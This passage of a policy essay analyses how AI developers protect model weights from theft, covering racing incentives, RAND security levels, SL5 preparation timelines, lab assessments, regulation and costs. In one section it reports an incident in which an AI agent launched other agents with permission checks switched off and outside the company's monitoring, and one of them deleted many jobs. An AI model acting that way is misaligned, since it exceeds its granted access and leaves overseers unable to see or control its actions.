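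Timing matters too. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version of the game that continues in rounds until one country builds AGI. If p is the chance that nobody builds it in a given round, C is what each country earns per round when both are cautious, and F is what a country earns per round by racing alone, then caution is stable if:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

Suppose the shared loss is 12 units and caution earns 2 units more per year than racing alone, perhaps because cautious companies have fewer accidents. With a 60% chance of theft, caution is stable no matter how close AGI is. With a 10% chance, it is stable only while AGI has less than about a 12% chance of arriving that year. Better security therefore makes an agreement more likely to break down as AGI approaches, which is a reason to negotiate early.

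Sharing the benefits is a more direct way to reduce the incentive to race. Suppose the winner has promised to give the loser 30 of the 100 units that sole possession brings. With a 10% chance of theft, the difference between winning and losing falls from 90 to 36, and racing is worthwhile only if the shared cost is below about 11. This discourages racing slightly more than a 60% chance of theft with no sharing does. The winner can also share medicines or money without handing over the weights, whereas a thief gets the model itself.

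*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers having companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. It builds on a model in which each company can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that states rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

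Such promises are hard to trust, because a winner powerful enough to dominate the loser could break its word. Mueller thinks rewards work best when countries already receive them and must keep behaving well to continue receiving them. A country that receives a share of the gains every year, and would lose it by racing, has more reason to hold back than one with only a promise of a share after its rival has won.

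## Why protection takes years and must begin before the evidence

The sixth premise of the argument for weight security includes the claim that developers have to pay for protection early. The claim matters most for SL4 and SL5. A company can introduce two-step logins within days of deciding to, but it can't buy a data centre that would keep out a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service, because nobody has built one.

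### How long the levels take

RAND (2024) expected AI companies to be able to carry out most of its eight most urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and restricting access to them, make up much of SL3. A year is therefore roughly RAND's estimate for SL3, though the full level requires further measures.

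RAND suggested that defences against the most capable attackers might take five years to develop and install. One of its examples, physical limits on outgoing data, starts at SL4. The other two, sealed hardware for the weights and completely isolated networks, belong to SL5. SL4 as a whole would therefore probably take between one and five years.

RAND offered the five years as an example, not a forecast. Ladish repeated the figure in the 2024 talk without vouching for it, and said he hoped a good roadmap could shorten the time. RAND's team later called for a national programme lasting two to three years, in a proposal for IFP, an American think tank. They wrote that if the country needed to protect its AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, it would still be years away from being able to. These estimates all go back to the same small group of people, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

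### What makes SL5 slow

Thiergart and colleagues devote the first version of their SL5 draft to protections that a company has to plan years ahead because it can't add them at short notice. Most of these concern buildings, chips, suppliers and staff.

The buildings have to stop signals from leaking out as well as keep intruders out. Computers give off faint radio waves and affect the power lines that feed them, and a well-equipped spy can learn secrets from both. The draft therefore follows the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, the power supply is filtered, and wireless devices are not allowed. The machines that run the protected models sit in shielded racks, which weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

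Before construction starts, the company has to decide which threats it wants to stop, because that determines which of the building rules apply. It then has to choose a site and a layout. Racks, cables and staff can't go in until the shell is finished. The company can hire more builders, but most of the shielding has to go in while the walls go up. Adding it to a working data centre would probably mean emptying the building first. The company may also need several such buildings. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft lets them work from offices in cities such as San Francisco, but those offices have to meet the same rules.

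With chips, the company usually depends on another firm's timetable. It has to tell the chip maker which security features it needs while the maker is still planning the chip, because the features must be in the design before tapeout, when the maker sends it to the factory. If the company asks too late, it has to wait for a later chip, since the maker can't add circuits to a finished one. After manufacture, the company tests a sample, for instance to check that the host computer can't read the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues say that such security features take years to develop. Ladish compares them with the security chips in phones, which helped to make phones much safer over five to ten years.

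A company may be able to avoid part of this wait by letting existing chips run only a small set of programs that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate the company's own software, and it wouldn't protect the weights from someone who physically opens the chip.

A data centre contains parts from many companies, and an attacker may need to tamper with only one of them. The developer first has to list its components and work out which are critical. It then assesses the suppliers and writes security requirements into their contracts that also bind the suppliers' own suppliers. Finally, it tests the parts that arrive for counterfeits and hidden changes. Large orders should wait until the developer knows which suppliers it can trust. Where only one or two firms make a part, extra money won't produce a trusted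 alternative soon, and Thiergart says there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States. IFP suggests a national reserve of critical components. This would allow faster building later, but a reserve bought before the checks were in place could contain counterfeit or altered parts.

Staff vetting also has to follow a fixed order. The company gives every job a sensitivity level, and each person then fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the top two of the five levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. Even a finished building can't operate until enough people have passed the top level of vetting.

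Paying for more investigators would shorten the queue, but it wouldn't give a private company a government's powers of investigation. Thiergart and colleagues think the government's help may be necessary, and getting it could require a new law. Official clearances aren't an easy substitute. Thiergart considers them too slow for the AI industry, and many of the companies' technical staff aren't American citizens. The number of security specialists is another limit. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, still short of the roughly 100 that RAND recommends for SL4.

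A company can work on all of these at once, so the total wait depends on the slowest chain of steps. Finishing the building early saves no time if the chips arrive a year later. Some steps, such as reliably screening outside data for hostile content, also depend on research that may not succeed.

### The plan to keep SL5 possible

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, began work in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. All the slow work would happen before that decision. Companies would presumably spend the six months moving the weights, cutting network connections and changing how people work. For instance, researchers could no longer write and run code interactively next to the weights.

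MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the Task Force's engineers, reports that the group is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies and is aiming for 2028. Mock centres should help, since a company that has practised the change is more likely to complete it in six months. But no company has tried the change itself, and 2028 is a target. If work had begun when RAND published its report in mid-2024, RAND's five years would end in mid-2029, near the end of the Task Force's range.

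RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. But it says a company that needs to reach several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest parts of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones. The Task Force's plan applies this advice to the whole industry.

IFP argues that creating the option to switch on SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI development, since nobody has to use the new protections straight away. But the option needs upkeep. Staff need to be rechecked every year or so, and each new generation of chips has to include the same security features. A company could also outgrow its protected buildings before it switches SL5 on.

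### When the trigger comes too late

Several AI companies have adopted policies of testing each new model and strengthening protection only after a model shows a dangerous ability. This way, a company doesn't pay for security that it may never need. The approach works well for measures that take a few weeks to put in place.

IFP criticised the policies of the time for asking too little. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only SL2 for a model that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. But a policy that demanded SL5 would still have a problem with timing:

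exposed time = time needed to put protection in place − warning time

The warning time runs from the test result that triggers the policy to the day the model becomes worth a top-priority effort to steal. If SL5 takes three years to build and the test gives one year of warning, the weights are exposed for two years. If the company has already done the slow work and needs only six more months, a year of warning is more than enough.

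The company could get an earlier warning by setting the trigger at a weaker ability. But to get three years of warning, it would have to recognise the danger in models three years older than the one it is worried about. A sudden jump in progress can also shorten the warning. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, and a jump of that size would cut a year's warning to five months.

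A company that gets a bad test result can use only one protection almost at once, which is to copy the weights to encrypted drives, disconnect them from every network and lock them away. So a trigger policy can work without preparation if the company is willing to do without the model while it builds stronger security. That willingness is hard to count on, because a model good enough to speed up AI research would be worth a great deal in use, and rivals may be only months behind. Managers who face a three-year wait will have a strong reason to decide that the test was too strict.

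### What preparation is worth

An illustrative example can show how likely the need for SL5 has to be before preparation makes sense. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and shortens the exposed period from 3 years to 0.5. If top-level protection proves necessary, each exposed year costs 10 units. Preparation then avoids 2.5 × 10 = 25 units of harm, and it pays if:

probability that top-level protection proves necessary × 25 > 1

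On these numbers, preparing for SL5 is worthwhile if the probability of needing it exceeds 4%, so a company could think that need very unlikely and still do well to prepare. Waiting for proof makes little sense, because much of the time available to build SL5 might have passed before the evidence raised the probability to 50%.

The threshold depends on the numbers, which are all invented. If preparation costs 5 units, the threshold rises to 20%. If 70% of the harm would happen anyway, because a rival could soon train an equal model, protection could prevent only 3 units of harm per exposed year, and the threshold is about 13%. If preparation provokes rivals into racing and this does 1 unit of harm, the threshold doubles to 8%. These changes can add up, but someone who rejects preparation still has to argue that the need is improbable or the protection poor, not just that the need is uncertain.

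### If AI can replace top researchers in 2027

The plan may be too slow for its main concern, a company about to automate its own AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project in November 2026, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If SL5 becomes possible between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, and a company takes the full six months to switch it on, protection will begin between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the forecast is right, that would be between six months and three and a half years too late.

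The people behind the plan knew about this risk. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project page of its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions predictions that AI could approach human-level general intelligence within one to three years. In May 2025 Thiergart said that the work needed to happen in one to two years and was probably about three years late already.

A late start can still be worthwhile. Suppose, in the same example, that preparation takes two and a half years and switching the protection on then takes six months. If the company needs the protection before preparation is complete, it must finish the remaining work first, but each month of work already done shortens its exposure by a month.

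| When the need arises | Exposed time without preparation | Exposed time with preparation | Harm avoided | Preparation pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months after work begins | 3 years | 2.75 years | 2.5 | 40% |
| 1 year after | 3 years | 2 years | 10 | 10% |
| 2.5 years after, or later | 3 years | 0.5 years | 25 | 4% |

Short forecasts therefore reduce the value of preparation, but they also make companies more likely to need the protection. Someone who sees a 50% chance of needing it within a year should still prepare, because the threshold in that row is only 10%.

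An important weakness of the table is that it treats every exposed year as equally harmful. A thief may need only one success. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the first year could also matter far more than the second and third. Thiergart thinks that AI much more capable than people could follow human-level AI within a year or a few years. If all the harm came in the first year, shortening the exposed period from three years to two would achieve nothing. On that view, a company that expects the crucial year to be 2027 should spend its money on whatever will work in 2027.

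### Measures that work sooner

A company could complete most of RAND's urgent list within a year. If it started now, it could have much of the list in place by the end of 2027, and some of it much earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic could improve even at this level, since security reviews rated both at or just below SL3, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Standards for less ambitious protection are also being developed. The agenda of a workshop on AI data centres at NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists a RAND talk on an SL3 standard alongside Thiergart's on SL5. NIST has since published a draft with basic recommendations for such centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary.

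Partial measures can be useful without stopping every state attack. If they cut the harm in each exposed year by 30%, they would prevent 6 units of harm over the two exposed years in the middle row of the table. They would also help in the first year, before a half-finished SL5 building can offer any protection. How much they would achieve against a leading intelligence service is unknown, because RAND's experts disagreed about this.

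IFP proposes that the government build small, highly secure sites that can run a model but not train one from scratch, as an intermediate option between SL3 and a full SL5 data centre. The sites would mainly be for testing the technology, but they could also shelter a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. A small site is faster to build and needs fewer vetted people. But it couldn't run the large number of copies that automated AI research requires, so a company in a race would be tempted to keep another copy in its ordinary data centres.

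AI might speed up the work. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, and a small separate program checks the proof. Writing these proofs used to be too slow for most software, but AI models can now write many of them. Leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, according to IFP, which is too much for people to verify by hand. The earlier worry about letting an untrusted model write security software is less serious here, because a false proof fails the check. People still have to make sure the specification covers everything that matters.

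Verified software would help most with the workaround for chips, which requires proof that a limited set of programs can't leak data. It wouldn't replace shielded walls, employee interviews or the hardware protections that SL4 and SL5 require. Attackers benefit from AI too. Shortly before Thiergart spoke in May 2025, someone used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. AI will probably shorten the wait for SL5, but the models best at this work are also the most worth stealing, so much of the help may come after the danger has begun.

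Slowing AI development could close the whole gap, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. Companies would need to hold back together for between six months and three and a half years, which would probably require an agreement or a law. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks covers about a quarter of the shortest gap and a small part of the longest. A slowdown also helps security only if companies use the time to build protections, and it can be shorter if they have done more of the slow work beforehand. Security can in turn help alignment research. According to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force wants secure data centres partly to give alignment researchers more time, by containing models they can't yet trust. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely.

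### Building for the wrong threat

A company that prepares early has to choose its defences before it knows what the attack will look like, a risk it would avoid by waiting. A shielded building, for example, would do little to stop a rival from distilling the model through customer accounts, as the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of doing, or from learning some of the developer's methods in a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn. Either might make stealing the weights unnecessary.

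Technical change could also make parts of the design ineffective. RAND warns that limits on outgoing data may stop being practical if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. The main threat could also turn out to be sabotage rather than theft. Thiergart argues that if China catches up, it will have less reason to steal American models and more reason to damage them, especially once AI is doing most of the research.

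In the example, a 50% chance that the protection fits the threat doubles the threshold from 4% to 8%. That is still low, but the risk of a poor fit can guide what a company builds first. Vetted staff and trusted suppliers help against theft of weights, theft of methods and sabotage, and they are among the slowest things to arrange. Security features in chips protect against fewer threats, but a company that misses the design stage loses years, so it makes sense to ask for them early. Limits on outgoing data protect mainly the weights. A company can decide on the exact limit late if it has designed its network so that outgoing data passes through a few points where it can install one.

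The hardest choice is which security rules to follow when constructing a building. The draft allows a lighter set for a company that wants only to protect weights and encryption keys, and a fuller set for one that also worries about sabotage, stolen methods or a model acting on its own. A company that chooses the lighter set will find it hard to switch once the building is up. If it expects to use the building for many years, the fuller set is probably safer, because the threat is likely to change during that time.

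## How well the leading laboratories are protected, and who must act

Which defences a company should build next depends on how good its present ones are, and outsiders have little evidence of that. In the best-known leaks, the developer had given copies of a model to people outside the company, and one person made it public without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a model made by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

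The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported one since. This is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. Suppose thieves succeed once every two years on average and one theft in ten becomes public. The chance that no theft becomes public in three years is e^(−0.5 × 0.1 × 3), or about 86%. Even if half of all thefts became public, it would be 47%.

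A theft can stay hidden because the thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place. An incident at Anthropic shows that detection can depend on visible damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's monitoring covered none of them. One deleted many jobs, and the company discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

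In another case, Anthropic learned of unauthorised access only through an outside tip. Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of the tip in April 2026. The contractors were able to use the model without its weights, which nobody took.

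In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights or source code, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*). An intrusion into business systems is weak evidence about the separate defences around the weights, though staff records and internal messages would help a spy choose whom to approach.

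### The assessments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and disloyal staff. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the results, and Reuters could not verify the story, Faisal notes. Other accounts, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), repeat the findings without adding independent evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully reaches SL3 and that SL3 is far below what it takes to stop China.

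Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious objection to the exact grade, because whether a company reaches SL3 depends on details such as how many people can copy the weights and whether one layer of defence still holds when another fails. An outside assessor could miss good defences or a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, so the true grade might be higher or lower.

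The objection matters much less to whether Anthropic could stop a leading state, because the company doesn't claim that it could. In its August risk report, Anthropic limits the goal of its current protections to stopping criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders, along with state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws, and adds that no frontier developer can stop such attackers yet.

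The exclusion of insiders also matters for the grade. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal a model, and a company at SL3 should be able to stop a disloyal one. Anthropic has defences that would hinder such a person, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but it doesn't promise that they would be enough.

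*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, lists of approved software, a two-person rule and hourly identity checks for the most privileged cloud accounts. According to the report, the company redacted caveats on six of these controls, without identifying which ones. Redaction keeps the caveats from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the two-person rule, for instance, has exceptions.

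Anthropic expects protection to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI is strengthening attackers faster than defences are improving. It also expects more attempts at theft as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. Closing those routes gives a rival more reason to steal the weights and, as the earlier calculations showed, makes weight security more valuable.

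### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic publishes every version of its scaling policy, so outsiders can follow how its promises have changed. In May 2025 it activated protections called ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, before it had worked out whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to prepare early and improve the measures through use. The protections included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

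In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger from biological weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people having a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. Few employees could steal the model, so by this reasoning they add little to the risk.

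This reasoning should be based on how many people might end up with a copy of the weights, not on how many might steal them. If a single employee posts the weights online, everyone can get an unguarded model. An employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of the company's models this way.

The narrower wording caused a dispute later that year. Claude runs in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team could physically reach the machines that run Claude. Habryka argued that taking the weights is not very difficult for someone who can open the machine, so Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. The technical part of the argument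 is plausible, since confidential computing on AI chips doesn't yet protect against physical attack.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in all its cloud environments without exception. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said instead that the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. On that reading, "insiders" includes people at a cloud provider with access to the machines. Habryka thought this stretched the word to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorised access to weights. Habryka replied that the policy's definition refers to access to the machines, which many more people have.

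They also disagreed about the danger. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year, and said Anthropic was not being especially reckless in using their data centres. He mainly objected that Anthropic had promised more in its policy than it meant to deliver.

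Karnofsky concluded that the policy was too detailed. Version 3, from February 2026, drops the fixed lists of controls for future models and instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their protection is adequate. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic promises a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. Less detail lets the company adapt as threats change, but Habryka could challenge the old policy only because it named the attackers it was supposed to stop.

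Version 3 also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends industry-wide protection roughly equal to SL4. Its own plan for these models sets no security level. Anthropic instead promises ambitious research projects on security and close monitoring of everything that happens in its AI development. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard by itself.

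Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, the company calls it plausible that AI could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing might arrive up to six months before the improvements are due.

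According to its archive *Previous goals*, Anthropic planned to finish a first study of isolated networks by 15 May 2026. It moved the date to 30 September to free staff for more basic improvements, and wrote that it doubted such networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built trial versions, mainly to measure how much they slow people down, and that it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the matching physical security. Running a finished model in isolation is also much easier than isolating a whole research programme.

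### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical. A High model needs security controls in areas such as access management, layered defences and auditing. OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches Critical until the company has worked out what protection would be sufficient. This promise is stronger than Anthropic's present one, but OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

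Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security of about SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI development and about SL4 for models that can fully automate it. The framework also warned that one company's security does much less good unless the rest of the field has similar protection.

All three companies make the strongest protection depend partly on their competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will match their overall level of safety, delaying its own models if necessary. Such evidence would be hard to get, because companies hide the details of their security from attackers and therefore from each other.

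### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that published a plan to reach SL2 and then reached it would apparently comply.

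Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it quietly for spying, the developer might not have to report the theft under this rule, although a warning could help other companies find the same intruder. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

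European rules are closer to that proposal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must keep the protection in place until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The code treats the removal of weights as a serious breach in itself and requires companies to report it within five days of learning about it.

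The code exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, which fits the earlier argument about marginal risk. But neither the code nor SB 53 requires every frontier developer to be able to stop a leading state from stealing its weights, and a duty to report theft doesn't help if the company never notices the theft.

### Why companies buy too little protection

A company pays the full cost of its security, both in money and in slower work, but bears only part of the loss when a thief succeeds. If criminals get the model and attack hospitals, the patients and the hospitals suffer most of the damage. Let s be the share of the harm that falls on the company. Looking only at its own interests, it will pay for protection if:

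Δp × H × r × s > C

In the earlier made-up example, protection cost 2 units and prevented 4 units of harm if alignment was easy and 9.6 if it was intermediate or hard. The company would pay for protection only if it bore more than half of the harm in the easy case, or more than about 21% in the other two. If it bore a tenth of the harm, it would never pay, although protection was worth an average of 2.4 units to society after all costs.

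Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft. It can wipe out a lead that cost billions of dollars, and some of their leaders worry about the wider harm. Anthropic has moved engineers to security work and delayed training, which suggests that it shares these concerns. Even so, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks.

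Competition makes the problem worse because a company that slows its research to protect its weights may fall behind one that doesn't. Even a developer that cared about all the harm a theft could cause might therefore hold back on security.

### Requiring protection

Neuberger argues in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) that the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal minimum for security would put every company under the same burden, so none would fall behind its competitors by complying. The strongest models come from a handful of American companies, so an American law could cover most of the weights worth stealing.

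Rules that require protection in advance would work better than fining companies after a theft, because they don't depend on anyone discovering the theft. If only one theft in ten is discovered, the fine has to be ten times the harm to affect a company's decision as much as bearing the harm itself would. For the worst harms, no company could pay that much.

Someone has to check compliance with such rules, and the argument over the December assessments shows that outsiders can settle little without access. Anthropic's policy suggests that independent auditors could review developers' safety arguments at first, and that governments could later decide which arguments are good enough. It already promises outside review of the company's risk reports, with almost nothing redacted for the reviewers, but this becomes compulsory only once a model can automate AI research and the public version of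 the report omits important information. By then it would be too late to start on defences that take years. Inspectors with access to the systems, not only to a report about them, could start checking for SL3 now.

A legal minimum for security could also become a checklist that companies complete while attackers change their methods. RAND's requirement that testers try to break each layer of defence helps, because a company can complete a checklist and still fail the test.

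### What only governments can supply

Companies cannot comply with a security law if they lack the ability to do what it requires. Rosen lists isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for staff as the main improvements, and argues that companies need the US government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise to make them well. The case for sharing intelligence is strong because the best state attacks rarely become public, so a company that relies on public cases will prepare for the wrong attacks.

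Intelligence agencies may not want to share everything, because they use secret software flaws to spy on other countries, and a flaw loses its value once companies fix it. But the US government now has a more direct interest in the security of leading AI companies. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by these companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banks and governments. Faisal points out that an adversary could steal those discoveries.

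A public–private partnership could spread the cost of the slowest work. The SL5 Task Force is a step in this direction, and the small government-built sites that IFP proposes would be another. A company has little reason to pay for such a site years before it needs one, particularly if others get most of the benefit. But participation is voluntary, and a company under pressure from a rival can keep putting off moving its best model to the site.

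That is a reason to combine help with obligations. Governments could require SL3 soon, since companies can reach it largely by themselves. They could also set a date for SL4 that depends on the government providing its share of the vetting, intelligence and secure sites. They would need to decide in advance what powers this gives them over the models, because a government that approves the staff and guards the building could cut a company off from its own weights or demand a copy. The obligations would also slow companies' research, and if they slowed it too much, companies would have a strong reason to lobby for their repeal.

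## What high security costs in money, speed and safety research

Ladish guesses that the strongest protection would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which is one of the few estimates of the total cost. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes what a company would have to build but doesn't estimate the cost. Some parts are easier to estimate. RAND recommends a 100-person security team for SL4. If each member costs $1 million a year, the team costs 2% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The SL5 rule that two top-tier employees must be present in a protected area adds little cost, since nine people can cover the 336 hours a week needed to keep two there around the clock.

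High security makes data centres more expensive to build, but a company might mind the delays it causes more than the extra construction cost. A data centre that draws a gigawatt costs tens of billions of dollars, most of it for chips. As an invented example, suppose the total is $40 billion, including $30 billion for chips, and that shielding, filtered power and guarded entrances add a fifth to the cost of everything else. The extra is $2 billion, or 5% of the total. If the chips lose all their value evenly over five years, they lose $6 billion a year, so leaving them idle for six months while staff finish their vetting would cost $3 billion.

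Brundage thinks the main burden of AI security in general is that everyone works more slowly, though companies also have to hire people and buy equipment. Money spent on security also slows research, because it could have bought computing power. In Tadepalli's model of research progress, a company that gave up a third of its research computing would progress about 17% more slowly. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If it covered all research and the budget stayed the same, the slowdown would be about 8%.

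### Slower work

Because only tested and signed code can run inside an SL5 weight enclave, researchers can't write a few lines and run them there immediately. Suppose a project needs 40 rounds of changing the code and running it, and each round takes four working hours, for a total of 20 eight-hour days. If approval adds one working day to each round, the project takes 60 days. If the team does the first 36 rounds on a weaker model outside the enclave, where they need no approval, it takes 24 days.

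Thiergart and colleagues designed the wider SL5 network partly for this way of working. Weaker models can stay outside the enclaves, where researchers can try out code that hasn't had a full human review. But researchers can't answer some questions about the strongest model by studying a weaker one.

The lack of an outside connection causes smaller delays all day. New data and software have to wait in a separate area for automated screening, and a person reviews whatever the screening flags. Staff can't bring wireless devices into the protected areas. They can't join video calls there either, because the areas have no cameras or microphones. The areas also have no windows unless safety codes require them.

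Selling the model also becomes difficult. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. The draft does not address customers, but a company that still depends on them to pay for its next model would have to sell them a weaker model.

High security may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Chips working on one large training run normally exchange updates many times an hour, but large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites combine their results once a day might work, because each site's copy of the model can practise tasks separately. Without such a method, a company with four equal sites could use only one for a run, which would take four times as long as it would on all four. The other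 three could still do experiments, and final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The limit would mainly hurt a company whose next model needs more chips than fit in one building.

### Vetting, privacy and foreign staff

Vetting continues after a person is hired. In the SL5 draft, employees in the third of the five tiers have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. In the fourth they also have to give notice of travel, and in the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave. An engineer with several job offers might well choose a company that asks for none of this. Brundage worries that strict measures could annoy researchers so much that they join a nearby competitor or leave the country.

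Rules based on nationality would be especially damaging. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A citizens-only rule would exclude a smaller share, because some of these researchers are now American citizens, but it would still exclude people whom the companies can't easily replace.

The US government came close to imposing such a rule in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directing Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The order was an export control, not a measure against theft, but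 a security rule based on nationality would disrupt research in much the same way.

Just Security recommends basing each person's vetting on what they can access. Most staff would need only basic checks. People who use unreleased models or test whether they can help with weapons would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo the most thorough investigation. That last group can be very small if a company follows RAND's advice to let no more than 20 people copy the weights. It would be larger at SL5, where anyone who enters a protected area without an escort needs the highest clearance.

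Privacy law limits how far a company can go in vetting and monitoring its staff. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone has to explain the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company can't show a suspected spy its assessment. Thiergart and colleagues also list staff monitoring in California and Illinois as an unsolved problem. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect the investigation, but an innocent employee who lost access would have no way to find and correct the mistake.

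### The burden on safety research

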